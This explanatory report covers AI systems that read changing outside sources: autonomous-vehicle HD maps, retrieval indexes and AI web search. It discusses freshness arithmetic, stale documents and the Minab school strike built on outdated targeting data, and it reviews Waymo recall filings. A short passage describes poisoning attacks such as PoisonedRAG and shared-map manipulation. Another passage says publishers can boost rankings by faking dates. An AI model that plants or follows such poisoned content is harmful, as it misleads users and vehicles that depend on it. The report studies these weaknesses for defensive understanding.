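# AI systems that depend on constantly updated outside knowledge: maps, retrieval indexes and live feeds

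## How AI systems read outside knowledge while they operate

Many AI systems look things up while they work. A self-driving car matches the street around it to a stored road map. A company's chatbot searches the company's documents before it answers, and a search assistant reads web pages that someone may have edited an hour earlier. Such a system relies partly on an external source, which is a body of knowledge outside its AI model that the system reads while operating and that changes independently of the system's code.

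An external source is separate from both what a model learned in training and what the system observes as it runs. What the model learned is stored in its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and stays there until a developer trains the model again. Observations, such as camera images or the words of a user's question, are current but limited. For example, a camera can't see a stop sign behind a parked lorry. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) called the parameters "parametric memory" and the document store "non-parametric memory". In practice, a model can use both. On test questions where none of the fetched documents contained the answer, the paper's model still got 11.8% right, presumably from its parameters.

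### Three inputs, and a test that fixes one

The system's action at time t is a function of three things:

a(t) = f( o(t), θ, S(τ) ), with τ ≤ t

Here o(t) is the current observation, θ is the model together with its code, and S(τ) is a snapshot, a copy of the external source made at an earlier time τ. *RTMap* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from engineers at Alibaba's logistics company Cainiao, uses nearly this form for a vehicle. Its onboard model takes in the current camera frames and a map built from earlier drives.

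A developer who tests a release deliberately fixes only the model's parameters, θ. Testers expect observations to vary, so they collect many of them. The snapshot is easier to overlook because it usually stays constant during the test, as whatever copy the test machine happened to hold. The score therefore describes the model paired with that copy, and developers can only assume that it still applies once a newer copy arrives.

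A model's answers can depend heavily on which copy of a source it reads. Lewis and colleagues took 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked the same unchanged model who held each, first with a 2016 copy of Wikipedia and then with a 2018 copy. When the copy matched the year in question, the model got 70% right for 2016 and 68% for 2018. With the other year's copy, it got 12% right for 2016 and 4% for 2018. This is an extreme case, because the experiment used only questions whose answers had changed. Lewis and colleagues presented the result as an advantage, since an operator can update the system without retraining it. But it also means that whoever replaces the copy can change most of the answers on a subject without touching the model.

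The snapshot is also shared. A dirty lens misleads one car, while a wrong map entry reaches every car that loads the map.

### A vehicle and its map

A high-definition (HD) map is a road map, accurate to centimetres, that includes lanes, road edges, signs and rules. Such maps are expensive to make and, according to *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025), even harder to maintain, because reliably detecting every local change to the roads is still an open problem. The maps that the self-driving developer Aurora builds for its vehicles have two layers, according to its account in *The Atlas* (2019). One holds the 3D shape of fixed objects such as buildings and vegetation, and the other holds annotations such as lanes, stop signs and traffic lights, which Aurora's staff draw on top.

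The vehicle uses the geometry to find out where it is. Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Localization for Autonomous Vehicles in Highway Scenes*, describe the procedure for the trucks of the company Bot Auto:

1. Inertial sensors carry the last known position forward, which gives a first guess.
2. An optimizer aligns the current lidar scan (lidar measures distances with laser light) with the map to settle the truck's height, pitch and roll. The ground makes this part easy.
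3. The software spreads 8,000 candidate positions around the guess, over a range of 0.5 m by 1 m and half a degree of heading.
4. It scores each candidate against two stored maps. One divides space into 0.8 m cubes and holds the average position and spread of the laser points in each. The other divides the road surface into 12.5 cm squares and holds how strongly each reflects the laser, which picks out lane paint.
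5. The average of the candidates, weighted by score, becomes the position estimate. A filter merges it with the inertial prediction ten times a second.

For the map of cubes, a candidate's mismatch is

D = Σⱼ (uⱼ − μⱼ)ᵀ Cⱼ⁻¹ (uⱼ − μⱼ)

where uⱼ is the place where laser point j would lie if the candidate were right, and μⱼ and Cⱼ are the mean and covariance that the map holds for the cube around that place. The candidate's weight shrinks exponentially as the mismatch grows. Since μⱼ and Cⱼ come from the map, a road crew that moves a barrier can make the true position score worse than a false one.

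In more than a million kilometres of testing on real roads, Cheng and colleagues found that roadworks and even mowing disrupt the match, particularly on highways, where long stretches look much the same. They update the maps daily and keep the scores for shapes and road surface separate, because a change usually affects only one of them. They don't address cases where both change at once, which they consider rare. The trucks use satellite positioning only at start-up because it failed too often, so it offers little backup.

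Once the vehicle has its position, it can take everything else from the annotations. Aurora's planning software uses them to prepare for turns and stops, including stops at signs that are faded or hidden by a parked car. A map can also determine where a system may operate. General Motors runs its map for Super Cruise, a hands-free driver-assistance system, through a tool that deletes roads and lanes that don't meet the system's requirements, for instance because traffic signals are too close together. According to GM's *On the job* (2025), drivers may take their hands off the wheel when the map and the sensors agree.

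Who makes these maps varies widely. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, maintains its own. According to Waymo (2020), staff first manually drive sensor-equipped cars down each street, then process the scans into a map and test it before sending it to the fleet. When a taxi later detects a change in the road, it automatically uploads the data, and the mapping team checks some of these reports before the other cars receive them. Aurora also makes its maps in-house so that it has data of the quality it needs when it needs it.

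Other carmakers buy their maps from suppliers. For GM's Super Cruise, a company called Dynamic Map Platform scans the roads and builds the base map. GM converts it, removes unsuitable roads and sends the result to the cars over the air. Nearly 750,000 vehicles have the system, according to GM's *Everything you need to know about Super Cruise today, and what’s next* (2026). In the United Arab Emirates, the Emirati company Space42 supplies the scans to Dynamic Map Platform, which processes them for GM, under an agreement reported in Advanced Television's *Space42, Dynamic Map Platform partnership* (2025). Mercedes-Benz chose a map from the mapping company HERE Technologies for DRIVE PILOT, which drives the car itself under certain conditions, according to HERE's *Mercedes-Benz deploys HERE HD Live Map for DRIVE PILOT system* (2021). HERE later supplied the map for BMW's comparable Personal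 Pilot.

A vehicle can also use map data recorded by other people's vehicles. In Du and colleagues' design, a cloud service merges the maps that many vehicles make as they drive, and later vehicles read the merged map and act on it.

### A language model and its document index

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers each question from documents fetched for that question. Preparing the documents for search starts long before anyone asks a question. Lewis and colleagues split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. They then used a neural network to turn each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with related meanings. The searchable store of these embeddings is the retrieval index.

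When a question x arrives, a sister network turns it into an embedding q(x) and compares it with the embedding d(z) of each chunk z. The comparison is an inner product: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. The probability that the system assigns to a chunk grows exponentially with this product,

p(z | x) ∝ exp( d(z)ᵀ q(x) )

and only the k highest-scoring chunks, the top-k, go on to the language model. Lewis and colleagues used five or ten in training. Their model weighed the answers it would give from each chunk by that chunk's probability. Current systems mostly do something simpler and paste the chunks into the prompt.

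They also search in more than one way. In the standard method, as Anthropic described it in 2024, the system searches by embeddings and by exact words, then merges the two lists of results and adds the top-k chunks to the prompt. OpenAI's file-search tool for developers does the same, but also reranks the results to put the most relevant first. By default, it splits documents into chunks of 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), each overlapping the next by half, and passes on at most 20 chunks. Developers can adjust the weight given to each kind of match, according to OpenAI's *Retrieval* documentation.

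The system uses only the k highest-scoring chunks, so a chunk in place k + 1 contributes nothing to the answer, however good it is. A new document that scores slightly higher than an old one can therefore push the old one below the cut-off, which has the same effect on the answer as deleting it.

The documents are written by people such as Wikipedia's volunteers, a firm's employees or a publisher's writers. The operator of the RAG system copies their work into the index at some refresh interval, and the model uses the copy. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) points out that developers mostly train the networks that make the embeddings on a fixed snapshot of documents, so the matching can fall behind even when the index is up to date.

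### AI search and the open web

AI search applies the same idea to the web, but the operator controls less of the process. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes the steps. ChatGPT first rewrites the user's question into one or more search queries. If the user asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8, it might send a search company the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". After reviewing the first results, it may send narrower queries, such as one about a particular drug at a particular conference. It ranks the results by several factors and writes an answer, often with citations. In business and university workspaces, the queries may go to Microsoft's Bing, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*.

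ChatGPT can use the user's approximate location and saved memories when it rewrites a query, so if a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, it may search for vegan ones. Two people who type the same words can therefore get answers based on different pages, and a tester who types them may get a third set.

Anyone who can publish a web page can contribute to this source. Search companies copy the pages, and OpenAI also runs its own crawler, which site owners can allow or block. The AI service then acts on the results, and so does anyone who believes its answer. OpenAI warns that results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises users to open the cited source, which leaves much of the checking to people who asked because they didn't know the answer.

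### What changes when someone else controls the source

A company that maintains its own source can test an update before its AI system uses it, but a company that relies on a third party may have no control over when the source changes, what goes into it, or whether anyone announces the change.

Operators lose more control over some sources than others. GM writes technical specifications for its map and decides when a new version goes out to the cars, but the age of the underlying scan depends on when its supplier last drove the road. GM had less control over public data on roadworks, because each state transportation department described construction in its own terms until GM and the federal Department of Transportation worked out a common format. More than half of the state departments have since adopted it. An AI search service has hardly any control over its sources, because a publisher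 can rewrite a page between two identical questions, and a search company can change its ranking, without telling anyone.

Notice is probably the most underrated of these. Aurora keeps every version of its map in a database and can list the differences between any two, so an engineer who sees a truck behave oddly can check what changed on that block. An operator whose system reads the live web has no such list unless it saves the pages itself. Ownership solves only part of the problem, though, because even Waymo, which decides what goes into its map, can't control when a city digs up a street.

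### Three ways the source can fail the system

The most common failure is a stale entry, one that was correct when recorded but no longer matches the world. A typical example is a construction zone that is not yet on the map. Waymo's cars can detect such a zone with their sensors and adjust, but a RAG system usually cannot make this kind of correction because it has no way to observe the facts directly. A source's freshness is the share of its entries that match the world, or the share of time that its copy does.

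Someone can also deliberately place false or manipulative content in a source that an AI system will read, which is called poisoning. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, stress that an attacker can do this without changing the model or the prompt that the user sees. In one attack they describe, PoisonedRAG, the attacker adds passages worded both to rank highly for a chosen question and to steer the answer. Maps that many vehicles update together have the same weakness. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, warn that one flawed upload could mislead every vehicle that relies on the shared map.

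A system can also fail when a change to its source, perhaps an improvement, makes it behave in a way that nobody tested, even with no outdated entry or attacker involved. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning and Li, 2026) kept the model, prompt and retrieval settings fixed and enlarged only the collection of web pages, sevenfold. Asked twice about a certain ship, the system had answered *The Devastator* both times; with the larger collection it named a different ship, *The Executor*, both times. Of 400 questions, 40 switched from one repeatable answer to another, some for the better, while overall accuracy moved by only 1.5 percentage points. This is a silent behaviour shift, a change caused by the source without a new release of the system, and an operator watching the accuracy figure would have seen almost no sign of it.

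Refreshing the system's copy more often shortens the time an entry stays out of date, but it also lets planted content in sooner and leaves less time to test each new snapshot before the system acts on it.

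## How stored knowledge goes out of date

The benefit of refreshing a copy more often depends on how fast the world changes, how old the data already are when they arrive, and how many entries the system needs at once.

### Age and freshness

Kaul, Yates and Gruteser (2012), in *Real-Time Status*, studied networks in which sensors or vehicles keep reporting their state to a receiver. They measured how old the receiver's knowledge is by its age of information,

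Δ(t) = t − u(t)

where u(t) is the moment at which the source recorded the newest data that the receiver holds. The age grows by one day per day and drops when an update arrives. If an operator refreshes a copy at every interval I, with data that are already d old on arrival, the age climbs from d to d + I and averages d + I/2.

Sending updates more often can increase the age of the stored information. If a system processes updates in order of arrival, too many of them make each one wait longer. In the simplest version of the model, with random arrivals and random processing times, the average age is lowest when the processor is busy only about 53% of the time. A mapping team that checks every reported road change before publishing it has a queue of this kind. The survey *Age of Information* (2020) covers later work in which the penalty for age can grow non-linearly. That suits traffic reports,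 which can lose nearly all their value within an hour.

A record's age does not show whether the thing it describes has changed. A ten-year-old record of a mountain's height is probably still right, while a ten-minute-old record of a free parking space may not be. Freshness is a measure that does account for such changes. In *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, Cho and Garcia-Molina (1999) analyzed freshness for web crawlers, the programs that copy pages for search engines, and checked their analysis on data collected from 270 websites over more than four months.

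Suppose that an entry changes at random moments, at an average rate r, and never changes back. The chance that a copy still matches the world a time s after someone made it is e^(−rs). The average over one refresh interval is

F = (1/I) ∫₀ᴵ e^(−rs) ds = (1 − e^(−rI)) / (rI)

When rI is small, F is close to 1 − rI/2, so halving the interval halves the share of stale entries. When rI is large, F is close to 1/(rI), and most of the copy is stale most of the time.

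Take a road map in which each segment changes once in ten years on average and the mapmaker releases a new version every quarter. Then rI = 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, and each segment is current 98.8% of the time. A vehicle that crosses 20 segments needs all of them to be right, though. Together they change at 20 times the rate, so rI becomes 0.5 and the whole route is current only 78.7% of the time. (Multiplying 98.8% by itself 20 times gives a slightly lower figure, 77.9%. It is wrong because all the segments come from the same release and age together.)

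| Time between releases | One segment, on average | Whole route, on average | Whole route, just before a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 95.2% | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| Three months | 98.8% | 78.7% | 60.7% |
| One month | 99.6% | 92.1% | 84.6% |
| One week | 99.9% | 98.1% | 96.2% |

These figures assume that the map is perfect on the day of release. If the scans have age d at release, the average is multiplied by e^(−rd). With scans three months old, the quarterly map gives a fully current route only 47.7% of the time. The delay between scanning and release therefore matters as much as the release schedule, and any time the operator spends checking an update adds to that delay.

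Roadworks often alter many neighbouring segments at once, whereas the formula assumes that segments change independently. For the same average rate of change, this clustering leaves more routes entirely correct but puts several errors on each of the others. Also, not every stale entry matters. A vehicle can cope more easily with a lane line repainted a few centimetres to the left than with a new stop sign. The 78.7% is best read as the chance that the map contains no error on the route, which is a much stricter standard than a safe drive.

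The same arithmetic applies to language models. A RAG system that compares the prices of 20 suppliers needs 20 current price lists, so its comparisons can often be wrong even when the index looks almost entirely up to date to its operator.

### Which entries to refresh first

No crawler can revisit every page constantly. Stanford's WebBase system, whose crawler Cho built for a doctoral thesis, held 130 million pages even in its early days. The operator has to divide a limited number of refreshes among the pages, and the obvious rule is to refresh the pages that change more often more frequently.

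That rule is worse than visiting all pages equally often. Lecture notes from Duke University give the result in general form: equal visits beat proportional ones for any mix of change rates, provided that changes arrive at random in the way described above. The reason becomes clear from the gain that each extra refresh brings. If an operator refreshes page i at frequency fᵢ, its freshness is (fᵢ/rᵢ)(1 − e^(−rᵢ/fᵢ)), and a small increase in fᵢ raises it by

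(1/rᵢ) [ 1 − (1 + rᵢ/fᵢ) e^(−rᵢ/fᵢ) ]

per unit of frequency. This can never exceed 1/rᵢ. A page that changes five times a day thus returns at most 0.2 for each daily refresh, since the new copy soon goes stale again. The best plan makes the gain equal across all the pages it refreshes, and it drops any page whose maximum gain is below that common level.

Consider five pages that change one, two, three, four and five times a day, with a budget of five refreshes a day in total.

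| Changes per day | Refreshes per day under the best plan | Resulting freshness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 66.8% |
| 2 | 1.36 | 52.4% |
| 3 | 1.35 | 40.1% |
| 4 | 1.14 | 27.6% |
| 5 | 0 | 0% |

The best plan copies the page that changes most often once and never revisits it. Average freshness is 37.4% under this plan, compared with 36.5% when all pages are visited equally often and 31.7% when visits are proportional to how often each page changes. Most of the improvement over proportional visits can therefore be had by visiting all pages equally often.

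The result holds only because the sum counts errors on all pages equally. If an error on page i has weight wᵢ, the page's maximum gain becomes wᵢ/rᵢ, and the ranking can reverse. Suppose the fastest page in the example lists recalled medicines and an error there counts ten times as much as one elsewhere. The best plan then gives that page about 4.5 of the five daily refreshes, the slowest page about 0.5, and the other three none. An operator who copies a crawler's schedule for a safety-critical source may therefore neglect the entries that need the most attention, such as temporary road closures.

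The operator also has to know how often each page changes. Cho and Garcia-Molina's optimization assumes these rates are known, as *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) points out, but a crawler that finds a page altered can't tell whether it changed once or ten times since the last visit. One way around this is for the source to send a notice when something changes. Earlier work assumed that such notices are reliable, but the 2025 paper found that assumption too strong and extended the model to notices that contain errors.

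### When a language model reads old and new documents together

A retrieval index often holds both current and outdated versions of the same information. A company may upload its new travel policy and leave the old one in the folder, or a news archive may keep every article about a political office after its holder changes. The two versions may differ by only one name or number, so their embeddings are almost the same, and a question that retrieves one will usually retrieve the other. If the index holds eight old editions along with the new one, and the system passes only the top five results to the model, the current edition may not be among them.

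The benchmark *HoH* (2025) tests how outdated documents affect models' answers. It contains 96,124 question-answer pairs, 219,463 documents and a mock search engine that holds both current and historical documents. Outdated documents lowered accuracy by distracting models from the correct information, and could mislead them into wrong answers even when the current information was available. Models that could otherwise admit they didn't know an answer became highly prone to confident errors once they read an outdated document. These errors are probably worse for users than an admission of uncertainty, which would have prompted them to look elsewhere.

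A document can also contradict what the model learned in training. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models, including GPT-4o, on more than 1,200 questions about subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records, using documents in which the answers had been altered. Even when a model could answer correctly without the document, it adopted the document's wrong answer more than 60% of the time. Models were less likely to adopt an altered figure when it was far from the truth, and more likely to adopt one when they had been less confident in their own answer.

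These models are now old, and newer ones may weigh documents better, but the pattern suggests a problem that better reasoning can't fully solve. Deferring to a document is right only when the document is newer than the model's training data. Resisting implausible figures protects against typing errors, but it also makes a model less likely to update on a real and surprising change. The right choice depends on when each claim was true, and many documents don't make that clear.

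### Withdrawn knowledge

A retraction poses a different problem because it changes a paper's standing but leaves the text the same. The journal often publishes the notice on a separate page, so an operator who compares the stored copy with the original word for word may find no differences and treat the entry as current.

In *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025), MIT Technology Review asked AI research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Elicit cited five of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, and none of the tools mentioned the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, and in a later test it cited five. The sample is small, but the drop from 18 to five suggests that much of the problem was missing retraction data rather than the model's ability to understand the papers.

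A model can't learn of a retraction issued after its training unless it looks it up. Thelwall and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, asked GPT-4o mini to judge the quality of 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had raised other serious concerns, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 replies mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. When asked whether 61 claims from the retracted papers were true, the model answered positively about two-thirds of the time. GPT-4o mini was a small model even then, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems.

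Deleted pages raise a similar problem for AI search, which can go on citing a page after its publisher has taken it down.

### Ranking by date

The most common remedy is to favour recent documents. A system can multiply each document's relevance score by a factor that halves with every period h:

score = relevance × 2^(−age/h)

With the half-life h set to 180 days, a year-old policy with a relevance of 0.82 scores about 0.20, while a month-old one with a relevance of 0.78 scores about 0.69, so the newer policy correctly ranks higher. But the same rule gives a five-year-old page with a relevance of 0.95 a score below 0.001, even if it explains something that hasn't changed in a century. No single value of h suits both exchange rates and anatomy, so an operator has to set h by subject or apply the rule only to questions about the present.

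The rule also needs a date for every document. If a page has none, the system must guess. Treating undated pages as new lets them outrank dated ones, and treating them as old pushes them far down the ranking. Dates shown on pages can also mislead, since many sites show today's date on every page or mark an article as updated after correcting a comma. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) added invented publication dates to passages and asked seven language models to rank them by relevance. The models consistently favoured passages with recent dates and moved some by as many as 95 places, although the text was the same. A publisher can therefore gain an advantage by changing only the date.

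Validity dates are more precise. Each entry has a start date and an end date, and the system uses only entries that are valid at the time in question. This works well for a tariff or a temporary speed limit, whose end date is known in advance. An operator can also give a whole map an expiry date. But for most facts, nobody knows the end date when they record the entry. Someone has to notice the change later and add the end date in the database that the system reads. A date of last review can be as misleading as a false publication date if the reviewer didn't check that the fact was still true.

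### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard compound and had once been part of it.

Counts of the dead differ. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 people by name, 123 of them children. The prosecutor of Minab county announced in April that investigators had revised an earlier figure of 168 to 156, of whom 120 were pupils. Reuters reported an earlier count of 150 students, from Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, in *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026). Other earlier counts were at least 165 people, according to Just Security, and at least 175, which The New York Times (2026)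 attributed to Iranian officials. The number of missiles is also uncertain. Airwars counts at least two and Just Security three, and an investigation that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried in July still listed the number as an open question.

The evidence that the United States relied on stale data is strong, but all of it comes from unnamed officials and people who know about the inquiry. According to The New York Times, officers at US Central Command, which directs American forces in the region, created the coordinates from outdated data that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied. Ali and Stewart separately cite two sources who said old intelligence was used. The Washington Post, in a report that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also printed, reported that the strike probably resulted from an error on the target list. Just Security reports that the agency's label for the building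 dated from when the site belonged to the naval base.

The site had changed long before the strike. By 2017, walls and separate entrances cut the school off from the base, and a 2018 satellite image showed painted walls and a football pitch, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the military used seven-year-old imagery. If these dates are right, even that imagery was taken after the walls went up. The label would then have been older than the image, and a careful look at the file might have revealed that the two conflicted.

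In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database, and the note never reached the commanders. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the entry, and that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Kaine's office also complained that the military kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target.

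Those reviews put a newer date on the record but didn't reduce the age of the information, because they included no new observation of the place. Refreshing the database more often wouldn't have helped either, as long as it drew on the same sources. The correction existed for about seven years but wasn't copied from one system to another.

Three sources told CNN that the military's platform for developing targets displayed repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officers bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Egypt Independent, which carried CNN's reporting, describes a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. According to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no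 official from such a team reviewed the site.

It is much less clear how far AI contributed. Central Command used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps staff prepare targets. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that human reviewers would have checked the targets in the last day or two before the strike. If they had seen an anomaly, they would normally have asked for software to compare new satellite images with old ones. Semafor couldn't establish whether anyone had asked.

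Later reporting gives AI a larger role. In unreleased findings, the Pentagon blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI, according to an October Bloomberg report summarized in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). According to Erfan, some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the Minab entry. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies.

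None of this establishes that Maven chose the school or that it malfunctioned. Overreliance on AI is a fault in how people used the tool, and Palantir's new features show only that such a check was possible. The two accounts of warnings are also hard to reconcile. If the platform did display alerts about old data, the staff who expected software to catch stale entries were partly right, and the failure lay with those who overrode the alerts. If the alerts were in a different system, staff may have taken the lack of alerts in Maven as a sign that the data were sound. The published accounts don't establish which happened.

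The Pentagon had still not released the findings of its inquiry in late November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). CNN reported in July that nobody had ordered the standard in-depth intelligence review. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence" and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The State Department said it didn't consider the mission's report credible.

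Maven's speed may matter even if the system worked exactly as designed. Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. If, for illustration, one entry in a hundred were stale, a force striking 100 targets a day would act on about one stale entry, and a force striking 1,000 would act on about ten, unless it also checked ten times as many entries against current conditions.

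## When the road no longer matches the map

Unlike the staff who reviewed the Minab target, a vehicle scans the place itself many times a second. An outdated map therefore usually leads to a wrong manoeuvre only if the sensors also miss the change or the software gives what they detect too little weight.

### From a wrong entry to a wrong manoeuvre

Suppose that a road crew closes the right lane of a freeway overnight and shifts the other lanes 1.5 m to the left, while the map still shows the old layout. The automated driving system (ADS), meaning the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver, typically uses the map at several stages:

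1. The software matches its sensor data to the map to find the car's position, and the new barriers and lane paint may make this estimate drift.
2. It chooses a route. Since the map lists the right lane as open, the route may lead through the closed stretch to reach an exit.
3. It predicts the movements of other road users, partly on the assumption that cars follow the mapped lanes. A car in the right lane may be about to merge when the prediction has it carrying straight on.
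4. It plans a path along the mapped centre of the lane, now 1.5 m from the real centre. A car 2 m wide in a lane 3.7 m wide has 0.85 m to spare on each side, so this path would put it 0.65 m over the new line.

Each stage builds on the results of the one before, so an early error can grow. Du and colleagues measured part of the first effect on a dataset of roads that had changed. They estimated the car's position once with the whole stored map and once without the elements their software classed as outdated. Removing those elements cut the average sideways error from 16.3 to 12.5 cm and the average lengthwise error from 68.6 to 63.3 cm.

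A sideways difference of 4 cm is small compared with the width of a lane. The full effect of outdated elements may be larger, since the filter was far from perfect. But the danger is probably greater in the later stages, where the software takes a lane or a rule directly from the map.

### How much weight to give the map

When the map and the sensors disagree, the software needs some way to decide between them. Bayes' rule shows what is at stake. Let p be the probability that a lane is closed, judged from the map and any notices of roadworks before the car gets there. Let h be the chance that the sensors report a closure when there is one, and f the chance that they report one when the lane is open. After a report, the odds that the lane really is closed are

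odds = p/(1 − p) × h/f

Take sensors that catch 95% of closures and raise a false alarm on one open stretch in 1,000. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

| Chance of a closure before the car arrives | If the sensors report one | If the sensors report none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.7% | 0.0005% |
| 1 in 10 | 99.1% | 0.6% |
| 9 in 10 | 99.99% | 31% |

In the first row, the map shows an open lane and nobody has announced any work. Even though the sensors are good, a report of cones is still probably false. Software that simply acted on the likelier explanation would dismiss the report and, if the work zone were real, drive into it. The mistake would be trusting the map too much, but to an observer it would look as if the car had failed to see the cones.

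The software should also weigh how bad each mistake would be. If entering a work zone is 100 times as bad as slowing down unnecessarily, slowing down is right whenever the odds of a closure exceed 1 to 100, and 8.7% is well above that. In the bottom row, a road agency has announced a closure but the sensors detect nothing. That still leaves a 31% chance of a closure, which is far too high to continue at full speed.

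Trusting the map too little is also dangerous. With the same false-alarm rate, a car that passes 1,000 open stretches a day would brake for a nonexistent closure about once a day, and on a freeway the car behind may not stop in time. A car that distrusts its map would also lose information that only the map can supply.

For some map entries, the car can simply follow whichever input calls for more caution. If either the map or the camera shows a stop sign, the car stops. This doesn't work for lane position. If the map puts a lane 1.5 m to the right of where the camera puts it, neither position is the more cautious choice, and their average doesn't match any lane painted on the road. GM's Super Cruise can leave this conflict to the driver, but a driverless taxi has to slow down, stop or call on remote staff.

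### The utility pole in Phoenix

Recall filings contain some of the most detailed public accounts of how conflicts between the map and the road end. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect reports it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. For a driverless fleet, the recall is usually a software update that the company sends to its own cars.

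On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. The collision damaged the car and injured nobody. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) covers 672 vehicles and lists two defective components, the driving software and the map. According to the filing, such a collision could occur only if four conditions coincided:

1. The pole, or a similar permanent object, stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
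2. The perception system gave the object a low damage score.
3. The object lay in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover.
4. Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

Philip Koopman, who researches automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that the map was correct. The alley had no kerb and consisted mostly of garage entrances, so its whole surface was drivable apart from an occasional pole. He thought the car had detected and correctly classified the pole, but a setting somewhere in the software treated hitting a utility pole as acceptable. That setting would have applied to every utility pole, so changing the map was only a workaround.

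The filing supports much of this, because the collision would not have happened without the low damage score. But it doesn't say why the score was low or whether the car had recognized the object as a pole. Koopman suggested that someone had set the score wrongly for the whole category, but he said this was speculation.

In the filing, Waymo described the map changes as ensuring that the map "meets Waymo specifications" near poles, which suggests that the old version fell short of the company's own standard. The map described the alley accurately but lacked an edge that Waymo's rules required. The entry does not appear to have been stale, since nothing indicates that the alley had changed after Waymo mapped it.

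A hard edge on the map keeps cars away from poles that the mapping staff know about, but if the city puts up a new pole next month, only the corrected damage score will help. The map fix was faster, though. Waymo began producing map updates on the day of the collision and started installing new software eight days later. By 6 June all the affected cars had both.

### Using the map to close flooded roads

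A map can also keep cars away from situations their software handles badly. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and kept going. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on roads with higher speed limits.

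The sensors had worked, and the filing doesn't list the map as a cause, but the interim remedy included changes to the map. On the same day, Waymo used those changes and weather-related controls to restrict where and when its cars could drive while it worked on a permanent fix. NHTSA confirmed that every affected vehicle had received the interim update by the end of that day.

The map can therefore quickly keep a whole fleet off roads that are likely to flood, but only if somebody knows which roads those are. A road that floods for the first time isn't on the list, so the car still depends on software that slows it down when it should stop.

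### Closed lanes on the freeway

The most serious series of events began in Phoenix, where one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past signs announcing a closed ramp and entered freeway construction zones that had been planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put operational measures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

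Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, lists two possible failures, either or both of which may have occurred: the cars did not recognize the construction zone, or they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second can occur even when the sensors have detected every cone.

Waymo's remedy included new software that recognizes construction zones better, ranks them higher among hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. The company also made operational changes to "better identify and mitigate potential entry into pre-planned construction zones" and to let remote staff help more. It began updating the cars on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

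Waymo left the field for the cause blank in its filing and never mentioned maps, so the filing doesn't establish that a stale map caused these events. The Phoenix closures were planned, so information about them must have existed before the cars arrived, and Waymo's operational changes suggest that it saw room to make better use of such plans. But Waymo didn't say whether it had received that information, whether its map showed the closures, or whether the cars would have acted differently if it had shown them.

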